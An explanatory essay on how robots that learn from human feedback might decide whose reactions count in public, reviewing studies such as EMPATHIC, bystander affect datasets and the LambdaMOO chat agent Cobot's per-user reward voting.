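# Whose reactions should a deployed robot learn from when many people are watching

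## Why a robot in public must decide whose reactions count

A robot that learns from human feedback adjusts its behaviour according to how people respond to it. Much of the research on this kind of learning has paired one robot with one person who agreed to take part. Robots on pavements and in hallways and shopping malls are watched by customers, strangers, children and the occasional prankster. Most of these people never agreed to teach the robot, and they do not all want the same things from it.

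Suppose a delivery robot is carrying someone's dinner along a narrow pavement and squeezes past three people standing between a shop window and the kerb. A woman laughs, a man frowns, and another man steps into the road to make room. The customer is indoors several streets away and sees none of this. If the robot learns from reactions, it can learn from the three people on the pavement but has no reaction from the customer whose dinner it is carrying.

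### How a reaction becomes a number

Four terms cover most of how such a robot learns. A *state* is the situation at one moment: the robot's position, the width of the gap, the people in it. An *action* is something the robot can do there, such as driving on or waiting. A *reward function* gives a number to each outcome, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In the formulation that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

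r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the designers give a robot 10 points for delivering a dinner and deduct 0.1 for every second on the way. Waiting twenty seconds for the pavement to clear loses 2 points and squeezing through loses almost none, so the best policy is to squeeze through. This reward function leaves out the man in the road. The designers could add a penalty for him, then another for brushing against coats, and keep adding more for a long time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. That makes it appealing to estimate the function from what people do and say when they see the robot at work.

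*Explicit feedback* is a signal that someone gives on purpose to instruct the robot, such as pressing a "bad" button in an app. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that carries information about the robot's behaviour but wasn't meant to instruct it, like the laugh and the frown on the pavement. Metz and colleagues define the terms slightly differently and count a spoken comment to the robot as implicit, because software has to interpret it. The speaker's intention is a more useful test for a robot among strangers, because only someone who means to influence the robot can try to mislead it.

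People give implicit feedback without extra effort, because they react anyway, but a learning algorithm cannot use a frown directly. Metz and colleagues describe a translation procedure φ that must first turn a measurement m, such as a few seconds of video, into a pair (T, r). The *target* T is the stretch of behaviour that the feedback is about, and r is a value for how good or bad that behaviour was. A statistical model has to guess both from a frown, whereas a button supplies both almost directly, because the app shows the customer one delivery and asks for a score.

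Cui and colleagues describe the problem as learning a hidden reward function Rᴴ, where H is one human. The robot's sensors detect a reaction x, whose probability depends on Rᴴ and on what the robot did. The algorithm then infers Rᴴ from x. There are three candidates for H on the pavement and a fourth indoors.

### Three questions about one reaction

When only one person is watching, a robot's designer can assume that any reaction the robot detects came from that person and that the robot provoked it. Working out who reacted and whether the robot provoked the reaction is called *attribution*. The designer can also assume that the reaction shows what the person wants, and that the robot ought to serve that want. The last assumption concerns *standing*, a person's claim to have their reactions or interests count in what the robot does. On a street, any one of these assumptions can fail while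 the others hold.

Even if the software correctly reads the man's frown as annoyance, and the company has rightly decided that pedestrians' annoyance should count, he may have been frowning at a cyclist riding on the pavement just behind the robot. The robot would then learn to avoid a manoeuvre that he did not mind. Timing makes such mistakes likely even without a cyclist. Cui and colleagues point out that people react after a variable delay, and sometimes before an event because they see it coming, so software cannot simply pair a facial expression with whatever the robot did in the same second. In a crowd, the software must also work out whose laugh the microphone picked up.

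Now suppose the software correctly identifies that the laugh came from the woman, that the robot's squeeze provoked it, and that the robot should respect her comfort. She laughed because the robot had pinned her against a shop window, so if the software scores laughter as approval, the robot will go on to pin more people.

A robot could plausibly mistake a frustrated person's smile for approval. Hoque and Picard (2011), in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, compared the expressions people put on when recalling a frustrating situation with those that appeared during a frustrating experience in the laboratory. Participants did not smile in 90 percent of the acted cases, but they did in 90 percent of the natural cases, while reporting significant frustration. Computers also found the acted expressions much easier to recognise, so a classifier trained on actors may do worse on natural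 reactions. The rate may differ in public, but the finding is enough to show that a smile does not always mean approval. Frowns are also ambiguous. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, a review of what the muscles of the upper face express, links the lowered brow to anger, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain and physical effort.

A robot can perceive everything correctly and still get standing wrong, meaning whose reactions should count. The woman may have laughed because she enjoyed the spectacle and would love to see the robot do it to the next stranger. Even if the software correctly identifies her, what she laughed at and what she wants, the robot should not oblige her. Designers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the man in the road because he is not paying. The customer's one-star rating for slowness is explicit and easy to attribute and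 understand, and the customer has a fair claim to a say in how quickly dinner arrives, but not in whether somebody else has to walk in traffic. Standing therefore depends on the matter as well as the person, and better cameras will not reveal who has it. In the framework of Metz and colleagues, the designer must decide in advance which stakeholders to consider.

A toy calculation illustrates how much the answers matter. If the robot scores the laugh +1, the frown −1, and the step into the road 0 because the man had his back to the camera, the total is 0 and the robot has no reason to change. But the laugh was distress (−1), the frown was aimed at the cyclist (0), and the step into the road was a real imposition (−1), so the correct total is −2. If the company then decides to count only paying customers, all three reactions drop out and the total returns to 0, this time without any error of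 perception.

### Principals, witnesses and people in the way

A robot can take people into account without obeying them. The customer is a *principal*, a person or organisation on whose behalf the robot acts. The restaurant and the company that runs the robot are also principals, and principals can disagree. The people on the pavement are *bystanders*, who are near the robot but haven't chosen to use it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, use the research literature's term, "incidentally copresent persons", and stress that such people have no obligation to engage with the robot. Bystanders can still be a source of evidence, and their interests can limit what the robot may do.

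If a wheel runs over the frowning man's foot, out of view of the cameras, and he cries out, the cry is good evidence of a collision and the robot should stop. In reinforcement learning terms, the cry changes the robot's estimate of the state but not its reward function. For this purpose, only the cry's reliability matters, and it would be just as reliable if the man detested delivery robots. The cry doesn't make him a principal, so if he then tells the robot to bring the dinner to him instead, it has no reason to comply.

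Researchers can measure how reliable a stranger's face is as evidence. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) had 30 people watch 30 short videos: ten of robots failing, ten of humans failing, and ten in which nothing went wrong. Participants wore a neckband whose infrared cameras filmed the chin and cheeks, and the researchers trained models to tell from the reconstructed expressions whether the wearer was reacting to a failure. Data from 25 participants were usable. The best model was right 65.8 percent of the time on people whose faces were not in the training data. That is a modest result, because about 58 percent of the recorded frames were neutral, so a model that always predicted "no failure" would have been right about that often. The figure was 60.6 percent with facial features from an ordinary camera.

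When Parreira and colleagues trained a model on 5 percent of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7 percent. They picked the training samples at random from the same session, which probably inflated the result. A robot in public has no such recordings of a passer-by, and passers-by do not wear neckbands, so the figure near 60 percent is more relevant. Even that may be too high, because these viewers sat in front of a screen with little else to react to.

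A person's interests can limit what a robot does even if the person gives it no signal. Serve Robotics, an American operator of delivery robots, expects its machines to yield to people on the sidewalk, whether software or a remote operator is driving. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026), by Streeter, the company's head of safety, describes learned models surrounded by a "rule-based guardrail system" that keeps the robot within fixed safety limits. If pedestrians' interests were instead just one term in the reward function, enough waiting customers could outweigh one man in the road. Considering only actions that leave him room, and then choosing the best delivery among them, prevents that trade-off. The limit also protects people who give no feedback, such as a baby asleep in a pushchair.

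An incident in Chicago shows how a bystander can be both a source of evidence and someone whose interests count. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking the pavement and captioned the video "Run route was crowded this morning." Coco apologised and explained that an error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. The runner's video was evidence of what had happened, and her interest in a clear pavement was a reason for Coco to prevent a repeat, whether or not she was a customer. She made her complaint public through the video, and the report does not suggest that the robots registered her displeasure.

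### What street robots learn from at present

No commercial street robot is known to learn from the reactions of passers-by. Operators have said a fair amount about what they use instead.

In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Coco's chief AI scientist, Zhou (2025), describes a strategy of training on the fleet's video, practice in simulated streets, and "continuous learning from human feedback". That feedback comes from Coco's own remote operators, who watch the robots and intervene when one cannot handle a situation. Each intervention becomes a training signal. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, a joint project of the University of California, Los Angeles and Coco, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise train a robot to imitate recordings of remote operators' driving. They add artificial examples in which the robot strays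 from its route and recovers, so that it can learn to correct its own mistakes. This work treats pedestrians as people the robot should yield to.

Coco Robotics (2026) presented its next model, Coco 2, as a shift from human-guided robots to fully autonomous ones that improve through "millions of real-world data points". According to Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, the software lets the robot practise in a digital replica of the city before it encounters people on the pavement.

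The other large operators give similar accounts. NVIDIA, which features Serve in its customer stories, reports that Serve's fleet collects about a million miles of data a month, or nearly 170 billion samples from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The Robot Report's *Serve Robotics acquires Vayu Robotics to enhance delivery robots* (2025) describes Serve's plan to combine real and simulated data. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports 22 million kilometres of driving and about 200 million road crossings, which feed a "continuous learning loop" for perception, navigation and safety.

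None of these short promotional statements lists all the training data, so an operator could be using pedestrians' reactions without mentioning it. Still, a passage about learning from human feedback would be the natural place to mention those reactions, and Zhou names only the remote operators.

Bystanders do influence the robots, but indirectly. A remote operator who sees a pedestrian flinch may brake, and the braking can then enter the training data. By then, the operator has already judged whose flinch it was, what it meant and whether it mattered. At Serve, the engineers sometimes learn from bystanders themselves. Streeter recalls that the company noticed early on that pedestrians guess where the robot is going from how its wheels pivot. The robot's steering system makes that cue easy to see.

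Learning directly from implicit feedback is still at the research stage. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers decoded brain signals into rewards and used them to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one trained on sparse rewards, and about as well as one trained on frequent rewards. A robot on the street has no access to pedestrians' brain signals. Yu and colleagues tested a street robot that asked passers-by for help when it got stuck, but it was a remotely controlled prototype, and most people walked past. Metz and colleagues mention that a system can interpret a lack of feedback as silent agreement, but a system that did so with these passers-by would have counted inattention as approval.

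## Learning from one observer's face in the laboratory

Learning from faces has gone furthest in the laboratory, where a researcher can have one person watch one agent without distractions. The starting point is EMPATHIC, which Cui and colleagues built in 2020 to test whether an agent could learn a task from an observer's face alone. In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers had asked people to teach with their expressions. Cui and colleagues did not ask their observers to teach or react, and as far as they knew, they were the first to try this.

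The agent has to infer the hidden reward function Rᴴ of one human H from reactions x, such as video of H's face. In the formal problem, an observation function Ξ links the two by giving the probability of each reaction:

Ξ(x | what the agent did, Rᴴ)

An agent that knew Ξ could infer Rᴴ from H's reactions. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays fixed, although H's reactions may change as H develops expectations of the agent. The notation covers only one H, so it does not define whose reward the agent should maximise if a second person walks into view.

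Nobody knows Ξ, the link between rewards and facial reactions, so EMPATHIC estimates it from data in two stages. First, people watch an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the people's faces. Then a person watches an agent that isn't given the rewards, and the agent uses the network's predictions instead.

### A taxi game with real money

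The training stage works only if the researchers know what the observers want, so Cui and colleagues gave the observers a financial stake in the task. Their Robotaxi is a cartoon bus on a grid of 64 squares. It gains 6 points for picking up a passenger and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three episodes each and earned or lost a dollar for every point. They started with $12 in poker chips and paid all of it to lease the taxi, at $4 per episode, so what they took home depended on how the agents performed.

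The researchers programmed the taxi to drive badly. After each pickup it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing again. They hoped these changes would draw out stronger reactions. The observers had a practice drive first, so they knew the rules. The researchers explained the camera only by saying that they were recording the observers' reactions for research.

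Fourteen of the 17 also watched seven short episodes in which a real robot arm sorted objects. They earned $2 when the arm put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else.

### From a face to a ranking

Before relying on a network, the six authors tried the job themselves. Each watched replays of the taxi game with the objects reduced to plain colours, next to video of the observer's face, and tried to rank the three objects by reward. Their score was Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Three objects make three pairs, so

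τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing averages 0. The authors averaged 0.209, putting about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). One author scored 0.569, or about 78 percent of pairs, and this result remained significant after a correction for testing six people. Another scored −0.176. Cui and colleagues concluded that the faces held enough information to rank the rewards and that people vary in how well they can use it. That seems fair, but it depends heavily on one author's high score.

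Two of the authors also marked every smile, pout, frown, nod and similar gesture in the videos. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but were not associated with either, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Reactions to losing $1 were also hard to distinguish from reactions to losing $5. A street robot with the same difficulty could detect that something had gone wrong, but not whether it had brushed someone's coat or knocked someone over.

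The network takes in head movements and facial *action units*, which are standard measurements of movements such as raising a brow. It puts out a probability for each of the three rewards. It receives no information about the game, so that researchers can reuse it on other tasks. The agent then combines these outputs over an episode with Bayes' rule:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m)

Here q is an event, x is the reaction to it, and m is one of the six ways of assigning three rewards to three objects. Each assignment starts with a probability of 1/6. Suppose the taxi hits an object and the network estimates from the face a probability of 0.6 that the reward was +6 and 0.2 for each of the other two rewards. The two assignments in which this object is worth +6 rise to 0.3 each, and the other four fall to 0.1 each. If the taxi hits the same kind of object again and the face looks the same, the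 probability that the object is worth +6 rises from 0.6 to 0.82. Several weak readings can therefore support a confident conclusion, provided they all come from people who want the same thing.

The network ranked the rewards significantly better than guessing on episodes held back from training (p = 0.0024, or 0.0207 when trained without the hand-marked gestures). However, these episodes showed the same 17 people as the training episodes. The network also tended to do badly on the people the researchers had found hard to read.

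Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues recruited ten friends as new observers for the live test and ran the sessions at home. The agent revised its beliefs as it drove and followed the best policy for whichever assignment looked most likely. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a random policy would have. In seven, the assignments that lead to optimal driving had the highest probability at the end, but in only three did the agent's belief settle firmly on assignments that put passengers first. Cui and colleagues suspect that the results were worse because the friends were unpaid and had no practice drive. The test is therefore mildly encouraging, since the friends' faces still carried some information even though the training needed paid observers.

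In the transfer test, the researchers used a network trained on the taxi game to score reactions to the sorting arm. They adapted it to output a single "positivity" score, averaged the scores over each arm movement and then over the observers, and used the results to rank eight movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). Averaging over observers could help because they all gained when a can went into the bin. If half of them had been paid to keep cans out of it, their reactions would have tended to cancel the others', and the average would have been a poor measure of what anyone wanted.

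### What the room and the pay settled in advance

The isolated room made it clear whose reaction was being recorded and what had caused it. The camera could see only one face, and there was little to react to except the agent, which the observers were watching closely. The researchers could also tell what the reactions meant from the observers' pay. When the taxi hit a parked car, they knew the observer had just lost $5, so they could label the video without interpreting the observer's expression.

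The game's setup also settled who had standing. The observer had leased the taxi and bore all its gains and losses, and the passengers and parked cars were drawings. Nobody else had an interest that could conflict with the observer's, so the agent could safely treat the observer as its only principal.

A passer-by meets none of these conditions. She is not alone, and she may be looking at the traffic or her phone. She isn't paid when the dinner arrives, and her interests may conflict with the delivery, since the robot saves time by taking up room that she needs. She also hasn't hired the robot, so even if it read her wishes perfectly, it would still be unclear how much say she should have. A company could pay volunteers to stand on the pavement and watch its robots, but if it paid them per delivery, the network would learn the reactions of people who share the customer's interests, not the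 pedestrian's.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge some of this, noting that people outside the laboratory are often busy with their own tasks, so a system would first have to judge whether a reaction had anything to do with the agent. They also warn that someone who knows that a robot adapts to reactions could fake them, which could harm others if the robot worked in a hospital, for example.

Even with one person and one agent, a reaction can be attributed to the wrong cause. AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) describes how Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, recorded people's faces as they played a version of the video game Space Invaders with an artificial teammate. One player looked confused and upset because an alien had just destroyed the player's spaceship for the first time, but a learning system could easily have treated the expression as negative feedback on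 the teammate. Candon had planned to study only implicit feedback, but she found it so hard to interpret that she now combines it with explicit feedback. She plans to study learning from groups in the future.

Researchers can find out what a reaction meant without paying people to want a particular result. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), people posed for a robot photographer, then watched a recording of the session and rated each of the robot's actions for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value. Their recorded reactions helped to predict these ratings. Separate ratings are useful because a single reward number cannot represent a robot that is both rude and funny. The woman who laughs at a delivery robot might rate it high for entertainment and low for social appropriateness,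 but a passer-by is unlikely to stop and fill in the ratings.

### Strangers' faces and familiar robots

*The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the situation of a passer-by, because its participants had no stake in what they watched. They were paid a flat hourly rate, whatever happened in the videos. The researchers recruited 109 people online and kept the recordings of 54, after dropping those who quit early or whose video was unusable. Webcams recorded these 54 as they watched 46 short videos, 40 of which showed a person or machine failing at something. This produced 2,452 recordings of reactions.

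The researchers trained a small network, BADNet, to tell from a single video frame whether the viewer was reacting to a failure. They labelled the frames in three ways. When tested on people who were also in the training data, the network had precision and recall of about 95 percent with two of the labelling methods and 90 percent with the third. On people who were not in the training data, it did no better than chance with two of the methods and averaged 63.65 percent with the other, over only four test people. Frames from one person's webcam look much alike, so much of the high score may come from matching particular faces. In their later neckband study, Parreira and colleagues got 51.5 percent from single frames of people outside the training data, filmed with an ordinary camera.

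Bremers and colleagues also noticed that some viewers never reacted, which gives a robot nothing to learn from, and that others laughed at a failure that worried someone else. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how often people show no reaction to a robot's mistake. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, rambled, left things out or said something irrelevant. After each exchange, they pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. This recorded what the users themselves had noticed, which earlier studies had mostly inferred from scripted errors or outside judges.

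None of the models that Janssens and colleagues trained on the faces could detect the robot's mistakes. The best had an AUC of 0.48, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random mistake above a random non-mistake, and 0.5 is guessing. The same method reached 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could read a clear expression. Seventeen human judges then watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. They were right 56 percent of the time and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 percent. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have exaggerated the effect, since a person who can report a mistake by pressing it has less reason to frown.

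Reactions also fade over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents recordings of 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and of 40 people posing for a robot photographer. In the third and fourth games, Nao's spaceship crossed to the human's side of the screen three times to help. In the last two it crossed once, and the players' faces moved significantly less during these late visits than during the earlier ones. Boredom may not fully explain this, because the late visits came only after Nao had cleared its own side. But reactions also declined slightly over the photography sessions, even though people became livelier as each photograph approached.

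If this holds on the street, a robot that counts frowns would seem to improve every week on a route where the same commuters pass it, even if its behaviour never changed. A tourist who frowns and a regular who looks blank could be equally annoyed. To tell tourists from regulars, the robot would need a record of how often each person had met it, which would require recognising people who never agreed to be tracked.

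### Whether faces have to express emotions

Many psychologists doubt that faces reliably show feelings. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which tested whether people make the expected face when they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. The average correlation between face and feeling was 0.31, and the expected face appeared in about 22 percent of the emotional episodes. The review *Faking It Isn’t Making It* calls the link better than chance but "weak and variable".

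Other researchers think the problem is the expected faces, a handful of stereotyped poses that leave out most of what faces do. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mainly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite "massive individual differences". The two findings are compatible, because faces can carry a good deal of information across thousands of recordings and still be a poor guide to what one stranger feels at one moment, which is what a robot needs to know.

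One defense of EMPATHIC is that a learning agent never has to name an emotion. Cui and colleagues' network maps facial movements directly to rewards, so it can learn to give smiles little weight if they predict nothing in the training data. It also needs only a rough distinction between good and bad. According to *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, studies of indigenous populations found that people from different cultures do not agree on which emotion a face shows, but do agree on how pleasant and intense the feeling is.

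The reply is a good answer to the objection that the method depends on a theory of emotion, but it does less to show that a mapping learned in one setting will work in another. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion has a visible expression depends on how showing it to others helped and harmed our ancestors. If people's expressions also depend on who is watching, then a network trained on people alone in a room may work poorly on the same people in a crowd.

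Negative reactions may also be harder to read from a face than positive ones. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people who reported more joy during a video also had more joyful faces, but sadness showed no such link, perhaps because the sad videos moved their faces very little. This result may not carry over to robots, because sadness is different from annoyance. If it does, a robot would notice the people it pleases more reliably than the people it bothers.

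### Reading the scene and asking the user

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given the software more information than a face alone. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, used vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in text, to describe the emotions of people doing craft work with a robot's help. Standard classifiers often mistake a frown of concentration for anger. The researchers compared each system's output with descriptions by human observers, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.860, and an older system that labels faces and objects averaged 0.771. The older system reached that average with outputs as bare as "neutral person", so the scores don't show how often either system was correct.

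Much of the improvement came from describing the scene. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini choose from the same seven emotion words as the older system, its advantage on emotion alone was small and not statistically significant. The older system's descriptions were gloomier than the human observers', and Gemini's were more cheerful by a slightly larger margin. That could be partly because full sentences have more room for pleasant adjectives, but a robot that wrongly judges everyone to be content would still be a problem for the people around it.

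In a second experiment, 40 people worked with a robot that botched a delivery, and Gemini's descriptions were less similar to what these people said they felt (0.693). The tasks differed, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but Hong and colleagues think the model is better at judging how people look than how they feel. Human experts may not be a reliable standard either. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts each rated for 40 emotions. The experts agree little on most of these emotions. A model can appear to fall below or rise above their level of agreement, depending on how researchers extract its ratings.

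Another line of work uses brain activity instead of facial reactions. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) takes its feedback from changes in blood flow in the brain, so the user does not need to speak or move. This could help robots learn from people who do not show what they notice. Shared benchmarks have stayed close to the setting of one observer in a laboratory. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), for example, invited teams to detect a robot's errors in conversations with one person. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), which looks at reactions to robots outside the laboratory, found little earlier work on how groups react to repeated errors.

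The most practical laboratory system responds to a person's reaction by asking a question. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people build a bench and pack boxes with a robot arm. For half of them, software monitored the person's face and speech for signs of trouble. It ignored any reaction that came more than three seconds after the arm had stopped moving, as a simple check on whether the robot had caused it. After any other reaction, the arm paused and the robot asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said yes, the software became less sensitive for a while.

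This version caught every error that the participants reported. On the bench task it took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for a version that waited for complaints. Reactions triggered 38.5 percent of the detections on the bench task and 53.8 percent on the packing task, and participants reported the rest themselves. False alarms did little harm, because participants liked it when the robot checked with them.

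Asking works here because the person who reacted is still present, has time to answer and is also the person the robot is meant to serve. On a pavement, a passer-by who frowned may have walked away before the robot finishes its question. The robot could ask its customer instead, but a customer whose dinner is on time will probably say that all is well, even if the robot bothered someone on the way.

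## Cobot, a chat-room agent with 254 teachers

The laboratory agents dealt with one person at a time. Twenty years before EMPATHIC, a software agent called Cobot learned from whatever group of people was in its chat room in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, anyone there could reward or punish it, and 254 people did.

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO, a virtual mansion described in text, at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Each user plays a named character, moves from room to room and sees what others there type. Users also have a large stock of *verbs* for actions other than talking. Someone who types "comfort buster" shows the whole room that they are comforting Buster. Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues counted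 an event there every ten or eleven seconds (*Cobot in LambdaMOO*, 2006).

Isbell spent several months in LambdaMOO as an ordinary user, making friends and suggesting the idea of such an agent, before the team brought Cobot into the Living Room in September 1999. At first it mostly spoke when spoken to. It specialised in statistics about users' social behaviour, such as who hugged whom most often, and this made it very popular. After it began offering these statistics, the share of events in the room directed at Cobot rose from about 3 in every 1,000 to more than 50. It therefore had a large audience by the time the researchers let it act unprompted.

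### Nine actions and two commands

Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. Four started a conversation about sports or politics, either by announcing that Cobot wanted to discuss the topic or by quoting a sentence from that section of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone types a phrase like "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same joins in. Cobot built its roll calls from a noun or a verb phrase in the recent conversation. It could also remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), introduce two users it had never seen interact, or do nothing. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000) that they included the last action so that Cobot could learn to be quiet.

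Users could teach Cobot explicitly with two commands, reward and punish, which sent it a positive or a negative number. Cobot also learned from several verbs that users already directed at each other to show approval or disapproval, such as hug and spank, but gave them less weight. People had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from either. A hug was implicit feedback if the user meant it only as a hug, but a user who knew that hugs trained Cobot could use one as a small explicit reward.

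The lower weight seems sensible, because the meaning of a verb could depend on who used it. One popular command, zap, gave another character a shock of static electricity. Isbell and colleagues report that a zap meant a friendly greeting to some users, like a playful punch, and extreme displeasure to others.

Every command came with a name, so the software could identify who had reacted, but not always what they were reacting to. It credited any feedback to the most recent of the nine actions, even though Cobot also chatted and answered questions between those actions. If Cobot quoted the sports pages, then gave someone a funny answer a minute later and got a hug for it, the hug counted in favour of quoting sport. A hug that arrived after Cobot had chosen to do nothing counted in favour of silence. The researchers knew about these errors and accepted them as noise.

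### A separate policy for each person

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent that learned a separate policy from each user's feedback, rather than one policy from everybody's. To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies of the people in the room. Each policy could also depend on circumstances such as how busy the room was, how many of the user's favourite companions were there, and whether anyone had recently started a roll call.

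The researchers gave Cobot a separate policy for each user for three reasons. First, people differ, so who was present was probably the most useful thing for Cobot to know, and a single learner would have had to discover that for itself. Second, Cobot received fewer than 700 feedback events a month but had to learn quickly, or users would have seen no effect from their training and lost interest. About 250 users can form 2²⁵⁰ different gatherings, whereas a separate policy deals with only one person. Third, the researchers expected a few enthusiasts to supply far more feedback than anyone else, and they did not want those people to decide how Cobot behaved towards everybody.

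Because Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, it could learn very little about someone who had rewarded it three times, even if a dozen similar people had trained it thoroughly. Researchers are still working on this problem. *CoPL* (2025) studies how to learn the individual preferences of a language model's users when each has supplied only a handful of ratings, eight in some of the tests. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes a compromise in which N users share K policies and each user is assigned to one of them. K can range from 1, where everyone shares a single policy, to N, where each user has their own, as with Cobot. *HARMONI* (2026) is closer to Cobot's design. Its assistive robot keeps a profile and a long-term memory for each user, along with a record of who is present.

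### Equal votes for people who reward differently

Cobot combined the policies using a method that one team member, Shelton, had developed separately in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. The paper starts from the problem that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's. He imagines a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room, with a dial for each resident to reward it. A resident who usually turns the dial twice as far should not get twice the control, but she would if the system added up the rewards. Cobot's users also gave rewards on different scales, because they could repeat a command. One dedicated trainer, User S, gave about 1.5 points of feedback per event, and another, User M, gave about 1.0.

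Rewards from the same person are comparable, however. If one policy earns more from her than another, she presumably prefers it. Shelton therefore gives everyone present the same total vote and uses the rewards only to work out how each person would want to cast it. The probability of taking action a in situation x is

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x)

where s runs over the people present. The vote vₛ is a set of probabilities for the possible actions, adding up to 1. The effort αₛ(x) is how much of their influence person s spends on situation x. Efforts add up to 1 across all situations, so a person who spends more on one has less left for the others.

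The algorithm casts all these votes itself. It uses past rewards to estimate which policy each person would like best and which situations matter most to them. It then adjusts each person's vote to get them the best result given everyone else's votes, and repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one person's vote would not improve that person's result.

Suppose Ann wants only action 1 and Bob wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2. The algorithm votes for action 1 on Ann's behalf and for action 2 on Bob's, which produces an even mix. If Ann then leaves and Bob's vote stays the same, the agent will take only action 2, which Bob doesn't want. The software therefore stores people's preferences and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves, without further training. Shelton adds that nobody could do better by "lying" about their rewards, though an equilibrium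 rules out such gains only while the other votes stay fixed.

One of Shelton's simulations shows why simpler methods can fail. An agent stands where two loops meet. One source rewards it for going through a door on the left loop, and another for going through a door on the right. If the agent maximises the sum of the rewards, it circles one loop forever and never goes through the other door. If it averages the two ideal policies at every step, it keeps changing direction and spends most of its time near the junction. Under Shelton's method, most of both sources' votes go to the junction, so the agent picks a loop at random, completes it quickly and comes back to pick again. Dithering was less of a risk for Cobot, whose remarks were over as soon as it made them, but a robot that must pass a group of people on one side or the other could easily get stuck in the middle.

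Other designers give some people more weight than others instead of counting everyone's vote equally. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant with several principals, each with a level of authority. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, within limits on what it may do. A manager can then have more say than a visitor, but someone has to choose the weights and put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Shelton set out to avoid comparing people's utilities in this way.

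### User M and four indifferent people

In five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, or about one every three and a half minutes. People rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, so about 19 in 20 drew no feedback. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 or more. User M alone rewarded or punished 594 actions.

For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to picking the nine actions at random. These users had either taught it too little or had no strong preferences. For User M, it learned to pick roll calls with probability 0.99. For User S, who had 69 events, it learned to pick remarks about the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice.

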